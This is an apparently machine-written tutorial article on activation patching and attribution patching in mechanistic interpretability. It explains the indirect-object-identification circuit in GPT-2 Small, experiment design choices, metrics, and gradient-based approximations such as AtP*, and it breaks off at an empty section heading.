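# Activation patching and attribution patching as first techniques for new interpretability researchers

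## Activation patching and why beginners are told to learn it

Activation patching is an experimental technique for finding which parts of a neural network are responsible for a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one internal value from the first run into the second, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and internal values rather than from its inputs and outputs alone. A related technique, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the result of the same experiment with less computation. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has written several of the field's introductory guides, tells newcomers to learn activation patching in their first month.

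### The parts of a transformer

The models are mostly transformers, the design behind modern language models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream at each token position. In GPT-2 Small, an old, small OpenAI model used in many tutorials, this vector has 768 numbers. The residual stream begins as an encoding of the token and its position. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output, so it amounts to a running sum of everything the model has computed at that position.

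GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with an attention half and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) half. The attention half contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to only the current and earlier tokens, then adds a weighted mix of information from their positions to the residual stream. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The neurons in the MLP half process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

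An activation is any intermediate value or vector that the model computes. A component is any part of the model whose activation a researcher can replace, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. A circuit is the set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. Nanda calls the term fuzzy in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. In *Attribution Patching*, he asks whether a model with one neuron for predicting words in "A" after a full stop, another for words in "B" and so on would have one circuit or 26, and leaves the question open. The concept is useful because many behaviours are localised, meaning that a few components account for most of the behaviour and the rest contribute little.

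The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, traced this behavior in GPT-2 Small to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Nanda said in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* that it was perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model.

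### Why observation is not enough

Researchers can inspect every activation in a transformer, but inspection alone doesn't show which information the model uses. Suppose the residual stream at some position reliably differs according to whether John or Mary is the giver. This correlation may be a by-product of some other computation, with no later layer reading the information.

Attention patterns can be misread in a similar way. A head that puts most of its weight on a full stop may be retrieving a summary of the whole sentence that earlier layers stored at that position, rather than doing something related to punctuation. Nanda gives this warning in *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook for TransformerLens, the software library he built for such experiments. The notebook also covers direct logit attribution, which calculates how much each head adds directly to the logits. This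 method is informative, but it covers only the last step of a circuit and misses any head that acts through other heads.

An intervention avoids this problem. The researcher lets the network run until it has computed some activation, overwrites that activation, and lets the run continue. Since nothing else has changed, any change in the output is an effect of the overwritten value. The crudest option is to set the activation to zero, which can wreck the output for uninteresting reasons. In patching, the researcher instead writes in a value that the same model computed on a closely related input. This makes the question more exact: what would the model have predicted if this one activation had been what it is on the other prompt?

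### Patching the residual stream, step by step

Nanda's clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". His corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the correct continuation becomes "John". He then patches activations to try to make the model answer "Mary" on the corrupted prompt.

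To score the answer he uses the logit difference, the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Under softmax, $e^{\text{LD}}$ is the ratio of the two probabilities. On a similar sentence about a bottle of milk, GPT-2 Small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35. The difference of 2.74 makes Mary about 15 times as likely, consistent with their probabilities of 70% and 4.5%.

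The experiment then goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store (cache) all its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Choose a layer and a token position. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at the start of that layer replace the residual stream at that position with the stored clean one. Let the remaining layers run as normal.
4. Record the new logit difference, and repeat step 3 for every other layer and position.

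Copying clean activations into the corrupted run is only one direction of patching, known as denoising; the reverse, noising, answers a different question.

In the notebook Nanda runs this on eight prompts rather than one: four sentences, each in two versions, so that either of the two names can be the right answer. All eight have exactly 15 tokens, and every name is a single token, because a patch makes sense only if position 11 in one prompt corresponds to position 11 in the other. The pairing also removes a nuisance. GPT-2 Small has a standing bias of about one logit towards "John", the commoner name, and this cancels when each name is correct half the time. On the clean prompts the logit difference averages +3.55, though it varies from 1.72 to 5.77 between individual prompts, which is a fair warning against relying on a single sentence. The corrupted set consists of the same sentences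 with each pair swapped, so its average is exactly the opposite, −3.55. Nanda rescales each result to

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean answer in full. A negative score means that the patch pushed the model further from the clean answer. Twelve layers by 15 positions makes 180 patched runs, and the output is a heat map with a score in each cell.

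### What the sweep shows

Nearly all of the 180 cells are close to zero. In the early layers, the only position that matters is the second subject token (the name just before "gave"), where patching restores almost the whole logit difference. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect fades at that position and appears at the final token, "to", where it stays through the last layer.

Some of this result follows from the setup. The second subject is the only token that differs between the two prompts, so patching it before the first layer turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one. Patching earlier positions has no effect, because attention heads can't read from later tokens and the activations there are therefore identical in both runs. And since the prediction comes from the final position, the information has to get there eventually. The new finding is that it gets there in one fairly sharp jump,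 when it could have passed through "gave" or "bag" or spread out over several positions.

TransformerLens users can also narrow down where to look next by repeating the sweep on smaller pieces, as Nanda does with each attention layer, MLP layer and head. Apart from the first, the MLP layers hardly matter, which fits a task that is more about moving a name than processing it. Nanda distrusts the result for the first MLP layer because that layer seems to matter on almost any input to GPT-2 Small. A handful of heads stand out. Some in layers 3, 5 and 6 act at the second subject token; several in layers 7 and 8 act at the final token, where the jump occurs; and a few in layers 9 to 11 write to the logits, some of them, oddly, against the correct answer.

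Patching only part of a head gives more detail. The effect of the heads in layers 7 and 8 comes from the content they move, while the effect of earlier and later heads comes from their attention pattern, or which tokens they attend to. Nanda interprets this to mean that early heads detect the repeated name, middle heads carry that information to the final token, and late heads use it to avoid the repeated name and copy the other one. This broadly matches the 26-head circuit that Redwood Research found through a far more laborious analysis. Nanda's quick version missed many of the minor heads and a whole class of "backup" heads that take over when the main ones fail.

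The heat map alone would not have been enough to confirm that story. It shows where the information about the second subject is, but not what the model does with it. Nanda points out that the heat map would look the same if the middle heads moved the name itself to the final token and the model checked for repetition only there. Patching one component at a time also doesn't show how the components connect. Nanda needed the attention patterns, and then the published circuit, to choose between such explanations.

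### Why the two prompts are nearly identical

A model processing the IOI sentence does much more than IOI. Nanda describes it as many circuits running at once. Some detect that the text is English, some combine several tokens into names, some favour common words over rare ones, some raise the score of any name that has already appeared, and others detect that a name should come next. A researcher who looked at all the active components together would be unlikely to identify the ones that determine whether the model predicts John or Mary.

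Changing a single name deals with most of this. The circuit that recognises English has the same or nearly the same activations in both runs, so copying them across has little or no effect. Only activations that depend on the changed name can change the output. Using the logit difference also helps, because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out.

An unrelated corrupted prompt, such as a line from a recipe, would lose this control. The patch would then carry over every difference between the two prompts, and its effect would be hard to attribute to any one of them. The control also limits the experiment: because both prompts share the same grammar and contain two names, comparing them can't show how the model recognises either feature. Nanda treats this as part of the design: each pair of prompts isolates one detail, and a different detail needs a different pair.

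### Nanda's advice to newcomers

Nanda's guide for aspiring researchers, which he updated in September 2025, allows at most a month for the basics. He means a full working month, around 200 hours, and he expects people to leave it feeling unready. Within that month he wants them to understand four techniques well enough to code each one on a simple model such as GPT-2 Small:

- activation patching
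- linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a model's activations
- sparse autoencoders, which break activations into larger numbers of more readable units (using one is enough; training one is not required)
- maximum activating dataset examples, the texts on which a neuron or other unit responds most strongly

Steering vectors and direct logit attribution are useful but optional. Learners can use documentation or a chatbot to help with the coding, provided they can explain the core of each technique correctly.

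He gives no separate argument for including patching, but the list suggests one. A probe can show that information is present, and dataset examples can show what a unit responds to, but neither tests whether the model uses that information. Of the four techniques, only patching is an intervention by design. It is also quick for a learner to try, since a full sweep on a small model takes a short loop of code and produces a picture.

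For practice, Nanda sends readers to ARENA, a set of coding tutorials by Callum McDougall. He ranks chapter 1.2 as essential, especially its first three sections, on tooling, direct observation and patching, and he recommends chapter 1.4.1, on causal interventions and activation patching. He also wants learners to code a transformer from scratch and suggests chapter 1.1 for this. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, the IOI exercises are meant to show what exploratory analysis of a transformer looks like. Some of the other chapter numbers in Nanda's guide are out of date. *New ARENA material* describes a reorganisation in early 2026, after which the exercises on sparse autoencoders are in chapters 1.3.3 and 1.4.2.

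After the month, beginners spend two to four weeks on throwaway mini-projects of one to five days each. Nanda suggests, for example, replicating and extending a paper which found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests. He recommends this partly because it gives practice in activation patching. Beginners then move on to longer projects, in sprints of a week or two.

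Nanda's earlier guides relied more on tools and worked examples. Nanda and Smith covered only prerequisites: linear algebra, some probability and calculus, Python, and how a transformer works. In December 2022, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* asked newcomers to spend at least a third of their time writing code and offered the IOI notebook to copy from. A month later, *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* described the field's core operation as loading a model, looking at its weights and activations, and editing them. Patching is a disciplined form of that editing, and by 2025 it was listed by name among the essentials.

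Attribution patching is on neither the essential list nor the nice-to-have list. Nanda does call it "genuinely useful", together with activation patching, but in a passage about research fads. He counts circuit analysis by causal intervention on model components among the past fads, and gives the IOI paper as an example. He complains that once researchers had found the small set of components behind a task, there was rarely an obvious next step. Individual heads and layers often had no single clear meaning, the full explanation was usually messier than the first account, and the tools to investigate further did not exist. In his view, finding another circuit is now a contribution only if it reveals something deeper and less obvious about the model. For that, he points people towards newer methods such as attribution graphs, which approximate the model with more interpretable parts.

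Nanda regards research projects whose end product is a circuit as played out, but he still thinks that kind of work is worth learning about. He also tells beginners not to worry about novelty or fads in their first throwaway projects. A task that others have already solved is arguably better for practice, because learners can check their heat maps against a known answer.

The exercise has since moved further from the research frontier. In December 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measuring progress on concrete test tasks. The team was disappointed with the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own, and found that most existing techniques struggle with large models, long chains of reasoning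 and agentic behaviour. One commenter on the full statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected that this sort of reasoning about impact steers people away from the curiosity behind important science. The team advises trying the simplest methods first, and its examples are prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's chain of thought, but not patching.

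## Designing a patching experiment: direction, corrupted prompt and metric

In his sweep over the IOI sentence, Nanda copied clean activations into the corrupted run, made the corrupted prompt by changing one name, and scored each patch by the logit difference. Any of these choices can change which parts of the same model look important. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used quite the same method.

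### Denoising and noising

Denoising, the direction Nanda used, tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run and tests whether the clean activation was necessary for the behaviour.

The two directions coincide on Nanda's eight prompts because each prompt serves once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one, so a noising sweep would repeat the same runs under different labels. The directions differ when the corrupted prompt doesn't require the behaviour. Nanda therefore finds it easier to think about a corrupted prompt with a third name, "John and Mary … Charlie", in which no name occurs twice and the IOI circuit isn't needed.

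In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain the difference with an imaginary circuit of three components. A and B feed into C, and only C directly affects the output.

Suppose C needs both inputs (C = A AND B). Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so a noising sweep finds both. Denoising only one of them doesn't restore the behaviour, because the other is still corrupted, so a denoising sweep finds only C.

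Now suppose that either input is enough (C = A OR B). Denoising A restores the behaviour by itself, and so does denoising B, so a denoising sweep finds them both. Noising A does nothing, because B still supplies what C needs, and the same is true the other way round. Here it is the noising sweep that finds only C. (The paper's own paragraph on the OR circuit swaps the two words in places.)

A slightly more realistic example is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both input words as important, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring only the head's output fails because "Peace" is still missing, but the neuron's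 clean value already reflects everything that came before it in the clean run. A strong denoising result late in a network is therefore consistent with many routes for the information.

Path patching replaces a component's output only in the input to one chosen later component and leaves the original value everywhere else. A researcher can use it to check whether head A affects the output directly or through head B, which ordinary patching can't distinguish.

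Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) later proved a version of the AND/OR analysis in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They added a third case, the ADDER, in which each input contributes independently and either direction finds all of them. They then classified connections in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit as part of an AND if only noising found them, an OR if only denoising did, and an ADDER if both did.

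To check the sorting, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one did about as much damage as removing two in the AND group, but very little in the OR group. The OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same function, while the AND connections tended to join different functions.

Most automated methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss redundant parts. When Chen and colleagues combined noising with denoising, they found more complete circuits. Deleting these circuits from the model reduced performance more than deleting circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The combined circuits weren't noticeably better at reproducing the model's output, though.

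### Backup heads

Redundancy is a bigger problem when disabling one component changes how another behaves. In the IOI circuit, late heads called name movers copy the correct name. If a researcher disables one, backup name movers in later layers, which normally contribute little, change what they attend to and replace much of its contribution. The disabled head then looks less important than it is.

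Heimersheim and Nanda treat this backup behavior as a kind of imperfect OR circuit. They cite a 2023 study of the "Hydra effect" in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. The remaining 30% is usually large enough to see. In 2023, Nanda suspected that GPT-2 had learned this behavior from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, and he had only anecdotal evidence of it in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) has since found the effect across model sizes and families, especially in later layers. The repair is imperfect, so disabling a head usually causes a small but noticeable change in the logits.

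Two heads that do the same job are fairly easy to handle, since a researcher can patch both at once. A head that switches on when another head is damaged is harder, because its effect depends on the other head's state, and Nanda says he doesn't really know how to deal with this. One partial remedy is to look for a set of components where noising all of them together completely destroys the behaviour.

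### Which detail the corrupted prompt changes

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI sentence, and each traces something different. Take "John and Mary … John", with the answer "Mary", as the clean prompt:

| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is now the other name, in the other place | The name and the position of the indirect object |
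| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is now the other name, but still in second place | The name only |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Whatever depends on the repetition |

A head that tracks the position of the indirect object could have a large effect in the first comparison and show no effect in the second, and both results would be correct.

For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt, which make it easier to work out what each component is tracking. Denoising tends to find too little, because restoring one part of a badly corrupted run rarely has much effect, and noising tends to find too much. Narrow changes reduce both tendencies. For confirming a finished hypothesis, they recommend a wide range of prompts that vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle.

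In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed how much the choice of which token to corrupt can matter. They ran denoising on 500 IOI sentences in GPT-2 Small, patched one attention head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they corrupted the second subject (the second "John"), they missed at least two of the three name movers, whichever metric they used. When they replaced the first two names with random ones and left the second subject unchanged, they found all three with most metrics, but no longer detected the middle-layer heads that carry information about the repeated name.

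Their explanation is that the two experiments trace different information. Changing the second subject changes which name is the answer, while changing the first two names highlights where the model processes the names themselves. A researcher who ran only one experiment would have found only part of the circuit, with no sign that anything was missing.

### Noise or replacement tokens

One way to corrupt a prompt is to add noise to the embeddings, the vectors that encode the tokens at the start of the network. Kevin Meng and colleagues popularised this method, which needs no second prompt, in 2022. They used Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) with a spread three times that of the embeddings. The alternative is to replace the original token with a similar one, such as "John" with "Mary", or "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

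Zhang and Nanda compared corruption by noise and by replacement tokens on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer version of GPT-2. They built 145 pairs of equal-length prompts with different answers, corrupted the subject, and restored the outputs of groups of neighbouring MLP layers at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits the earlier claim that the early-to-middle MLP layers retrieve facts. The peak was barely visible with replacement tokens. Across group sizes, the peaks were two to five times higher with noise.

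The IOI experiments suggest a reason. On clean prompts, the name mover heads give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. If the second subject is replaced with the other name, the heads behave as usual, with the roles of the two names reversed. With noise, their attention is split between the names, 0.26 to the correct one and 0.21 to the other. The noise removes the information about who is giving the bag and also disturbs the mechanism that uses it.

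Restoring the middle-layer heads that feed the name movers recovered the whole logit difference when the prompt was corrupted with replacement tokens (a normalised score of 1.04), but only about half when it was corrupted with noise (0.49). Under noise, one early head that normally helps with the task appeared to hurt it. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative but recommend replacement tokens whenever a suitable swap exists.

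Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peaks. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, the largest model tested at 6 billion parameters, replacement gave sharper peaks than noise, by up to a factor of four. On multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.

More recent work on a somewhat larger model mostly supports them. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French when it reads a particular Latin phrase. They corrupted the phrase either with noise or with common English words. In six of ten test cases, the noise produced degenerate text such as repeated characters and code fragments. But at the three later layers they compared, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

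At layer 3, however, patching recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with ordinary words. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the noise had damaged the surrounding tokens too much for the next few layers to use the restored activation. Noise can therefore hide an effect as well as inflate one. The change of method altered the early-layer percentages but not the overall outline of their circuit.

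The amount of noise matters too. When Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied it in GPT-2 Small for *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, the recovered circuit changed. Some researchers still use noise, although Heimersheim and Nanda thought in 2024 that it had largely fallen out of use. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models evaluate sources, uses the same setting of three standard deviations and averages over ten random draws.

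### The logit difference and its main pitfall

The usual score is the normalised logit difference from Nanda's sweep, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than any other single metric, largely because each component's addition to the residual stream changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. A head that always lowers a repeated name's logit by 1 therefore scores about the same whatever the rest of the model does.

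Its main weakness is that it can reward damage. Suppose the clean run scores +3 and the corrupted run −3. A patch that simply wrecks the output, so that the model no longer prefers either name, brings the logit difference to 0, and its normalised score is

$$\frac{0 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = 0.5$$

If the corrupted prompt favours "John", a patch that wrecks the model's output can move the score close to 0, which on a heat map looks like restoring half of the behaviour. Checking the log probability of each name separately helps to tell the two apart. If the patch has restored something, the log probability of "Mary" should rise; if only that of "John" has fallen, the patch may just have lowered the wrong answer. A corrupted prompt that favours neither name also helps, because its score is already close to 0 and wrecking the output barely raises it.

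Nanda gives an example where the ambiguity arises without any general damage. The clean prompt asks for the location of the Eiffel Tower and the corrupted one for that of the Colosseum, both split into four tokens. Patching at either the third or the fourth token raises the logit for "Paris" relative to "Rome". Nanda guesses that the model recognises one landmark a token earlier than the other. One patch would then supply information about the Eiffel Tower and the other would only remove information about the Colosseum, but the logit difference alone doesn't distinguish these effects.

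### Other metrics

Probability is the most intuitive alternative, but probably the most misleading, because the same contribution can look trivial or decisive depending on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.2% to only about 1.5%, but raises 27% to 73%. In Zhang and Nanda's factual recall experiments with replacement tokens, the effects at the subject's last token added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

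Probability can also miss components that work against the right answer, such as the two negative name mover heads in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit. When the second mention of the subject was replaced, the average effect of a head on the correct name's probability was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015. A harmful head counted as detected only if its effect was −0.027 or lower, two standard deviations below the mean. One of the negative name movers, head 11.10 (layer 11, head 10, counting from zero), was missed because its effect was −0.022.

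The probability of the correct name had almost no room to fall. It averaged only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so even a head that drove it to zero could score no lower than −0.03. The logit difference has no such floor, and it detected both negative heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and the probability metric missed both heads, while the logit difference still detected them.

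Log probability avoids most of the distortion at low values, but it levels off once the model is confident of the right answer. It also can't distinguish a component that favours "Mary" from one that favours names in general. Accuracy is cruder still. If ten heads each contribute a little, accuracy may register only the one that happens to push "Mary" into first place and miss the other nine. But it may be the right metric for a final check that a circuit can do the task.

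Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved from the clean one. It penalises a change in either direction, which is useful when negative heads are involved, because a circuit that leaves them out can otherwise appear to perform better than the full model. But it also counts changes in tokens unrelated to the task.

Researchers haven't settled on one metric. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, uses the same kind of normalised score as Nanda, while *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) still measures each attention head's effect by the change in probability.

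### Patching several layers at once

When single layers show little effect, some researchers restore a sliding window of neighbouring layers together and plot the result at the middle of the window. Meng and colleagues used windows of ten layers. Nanda suspects they needed such large windows because they measured probability, which makes a substantial change in the logits look negligible.

Zhang and Nanda compared patching a window of layers jointly with patching the same layers one at a time and summing the effects. In the original setting, which corrupts the prompt with noise and uses probability as the metric, joint patching gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects for windows of three, five and ten layers. Patching single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

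The extra effect may be real. Several layers may do together what none can do alone, and restoring them all also stops corrupted information from re-entering between them. But the effect comes from patching the whole window, and readers of a plot with one point per layer may attribute it to the middle layer. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

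### A reasonable default

A newcomer can sensibly start with two prompts, one made by replacing a token in the other, then run a denoising sweep over the residual stream and measure the logit difference. The next step is to patch heads and MLP layers, followed by path patching between the few components that stand out. Repeating the sweep with noising, using a corrupted prompt that doesn't call for the behaviour, shows which components are necessary and which are redundant. Zhang and Nanda tested only denoising, so their advice about metrics and corruption may not apply to noising.

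Calculating extra metrics adds almost no work once the model has run. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest keeping a table with a row for each patch and a column for each metric, and investigating cases where the metrics lead to different conclusions.

Extra prompts take more compute, but they matter at least as much. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects of the connections in GPT-2 Small prompt by prompt, and found that the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. Using faster approximate methods, they also found that rewording the prompts changed the resulting circuits less than resampling the dataset did. However, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that different sentence templates tend to activate different circuits.

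However, different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits varied with how common the input tokens were, but each circuit's connections largely worked on the others' inputs. If two prompts give different heat maps, the researcher should test the components found with each prompt on the other before concluding that the model solves the task in two ways.

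To test a candidate circuit, the researcher runs the model on clean prompts, noises everything outside the circuit, and checks that the behaviour persists. Denoising the circuit inside a corrupted run is a different test because, as Miller and colleagues point out, it lets the clean signal travel through connections that aren't in the circuit. To rule this out, the researcher has to noise the individual connections outside the circuit, not just the components.

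## Attribution patching: the gradient approximation and its errors

A patching sweep runs the model once for each activation it replaces. A sweep over the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small takes little time, but the time grows quickly with individual neurons, long prompts and large models. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Nanda developed with colleagues at Anthropic, uses gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches at once.

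### Deriving the estimate

Take one activation, such as the output of one head at one position. Let $m(a)$ be the metric on the corrupted prompt when that activation has the value $a$ and the model computes everything after it as usual. The corrupted run gives $m(a_{\text{corr}})$ and a patched run gives $m(a_{\text{clean}})$. Attribution patching skips the patched run and follows the slope of $m$ at the corrupted value instead:

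$$m(a_{\text{clean}}) - m(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla m(a_{\text{corr}})$$

The gradient $\nabla m$ has one entry for each number in the activation, giving the rate at which the metric changes as that number increases. A head's output in GPT-2 Small has 64 numbers, so the researcher multiplies the change in each number by its gradient entry and sums the 64 products. For noising, the researcher takes the gradient from the clean run and subtracts the clean activation from the corrupted one.

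One clean forward pass gives every $a_{\text{clean}}$, and one corrupted forward pass gives every $a_{\text{corr}}$. A single backward pass gives all the gradients, because backpropagation starts at the metric and works back through the layers, calculating the gradient at each activation. Training uses these gradients only to calculate the gradients of the weights, but here the researcher stores them. After these three passes, each estimate takes only a little arithmetic.

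The estimated score for an attention layer is also the sum of the estimated scores for its heads. This holds only within a layer, because changing an earlier head also changes what later heads compute.

### The saving on GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads (48 layers of 25), so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. A backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, or 1/30,000 of the compute.

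Nanda admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair. A sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, which takes 1,200 runs, and then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter. That reduces attribution patching's advantage to a factor of about 300. The gap is wider for neurons. The same model has 307,200 of them, so patching each one at each position would take over 30 million runs.

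### How close the estimates come

In 2023 Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching gave close estimates for head outputs, the queries, keys and values inside heads, and the outputs of most layers. Its estimates were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. It still recovered the broad outline of the IOI circuit, and even the inaccurate residual stream heat map roughly showed where the information went.

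Later measurements show the same pattern. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found median errors of 4–7% for attention heads in four models and 42–45% for the residual stream in two.

They also found that the error was around 33–35% when patching a neuron's input, before its activation function, but only 4–6% when patching its output. Kramár and colleagues point out that this choice makes no difference to a real patch, because the input determines the output. Using the output therefore removes one source of curvature from the estimate with no drawback.

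### Where the straight line fails

A common cause of error is saturation, in which a function is so flat at the starting point that its slope reveals little about what happens further away. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, is a convenient example because an attention weight follows this curve when only one of the head's attention scores changes. Suppose a patch moves $x$ from −4 to 4. The weight rises from 0.02 to 0.98, a change of 0.96. But the slope at −4 is only 0.0177, and over a distance of 8 the linear estimate is

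$$8 \times 0.0177 = 0.14$$

The head's attention to a token has gone from almost none to nearly all, but the estimate captures only about a seventh of that change. When the starting point is on the steep part of the curve, the estimate is too large instead. From 0 to 8, the true change is 0.5 and the estimate is 2.

Layer normalisation causes most of the linear estimate's error in the residual stream. It rescales the residual stream vector to a standard length before each layer uses it, so stretching the vector has no effect and the gradient along its direction is zero. Suppose the corrupted vector points east and the clean one points north, both with length 1. A real patch replaces the eastward part with a northward one. The linear estimate includes the added northward part but ignores the loss of the eastward part, because the gradient in that direction is zero.

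A single head usually adds a small vector nearly perpendicular to the residual stream, so the problem hardly arises there. Nanda expected the estimate to be nearly perfect for the residual stream close to the last layer, where little computation remains, and was surprised that layer normalisation alone could make it inaccurate. He suggests treating the normalisation's scaling factor as a constant in the backward pass.

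The estimate can also fail when an effect depends on several features together. Suppose the metric is $x \times y$ and a patch moves both from 0 to 1. The true change is 1, but the estimate is 0 because both slopes are zero at the start. If $y$ is already 1 in both runs, the estimate for changing $x$ is exact. Changing only one detail between the two prompts creates this second situation by keeping the rest of the context fixed, which is another reason to do it.

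Nanda argues that attribution patching therefore mostly fails where activation patching also fails, since a real patch of $x$ alone would also show no effect. But his argument doesn't cover large activations, such as a residual stream vector, which may contain both $x$ and $y$. A real patch of that vector captures their joint effect, which the estimate misses.

His explanation for the first MLP layer is more tentative. In GPT-2 Small, this layer seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, which can take only about 50,000 distinct values, so the slope at one token's value may poorly predict what happens at another's.

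### AtP\*: saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for false negatives, meaning important components that receive low scores. They found two kinds in the Pythia models and built a fix for each into a variant called AtP\*.

Many of the missed components were queries and keys, the vectors from which a head calculates its attention weights. Saturation caused these misses, as in the sigmoid example. AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly, using the patched query or key, and applies the gradient only from that point on. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

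Attribution patching missed other components because their direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is about zero. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, the direct effect is no longer cancelled, so the neuron's score is no longer zero. Three neurons in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model improved most from this fix. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if cancellation caused the error, but the third had no direct effect.

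Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any of the non-gradient shortcuts that Kramár and colleagues tried, and AtP\* usually did better still. AtP\*'s extra backward passes helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations tend to be specific to one prompt. For a set of prompts, they recommend only the attention fix, or neither fix when studying neurons. They compared the rankings of components rather than the sizes of their effects, so their results don't show how accurate the individual estimates are.

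### Integrated gradients

Another fix, called integrated gradients, is to average the slope at several points between the corrupted and clean values, then multiply by the difference between those values. With more points, the estimate approaches the exact effect of the patch, because summing a function's slope along a path gives its total change. In the sigmoid example, slopes at only four points (−3, −1, 1 and 3) give an estimate of 0.97, against a true change of 0.96.

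Each component needs its own path. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten points per head takes 10,240 forward and backward passes for one prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 days per task on one GPU. Patching all 1,024 heads directly would take only 1,024 forward passes, so at this level of detail the approximation takes more compute than the experiment it replaces.

Automated circuit searches often use a version that takes less compute by moving all the activations along their paths together. The compute needed doesn't grow with the number of components, but each score then includes interactions with everything else that moved, so it no longer estimates the effect of patching one component alone.

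### Relevance patching

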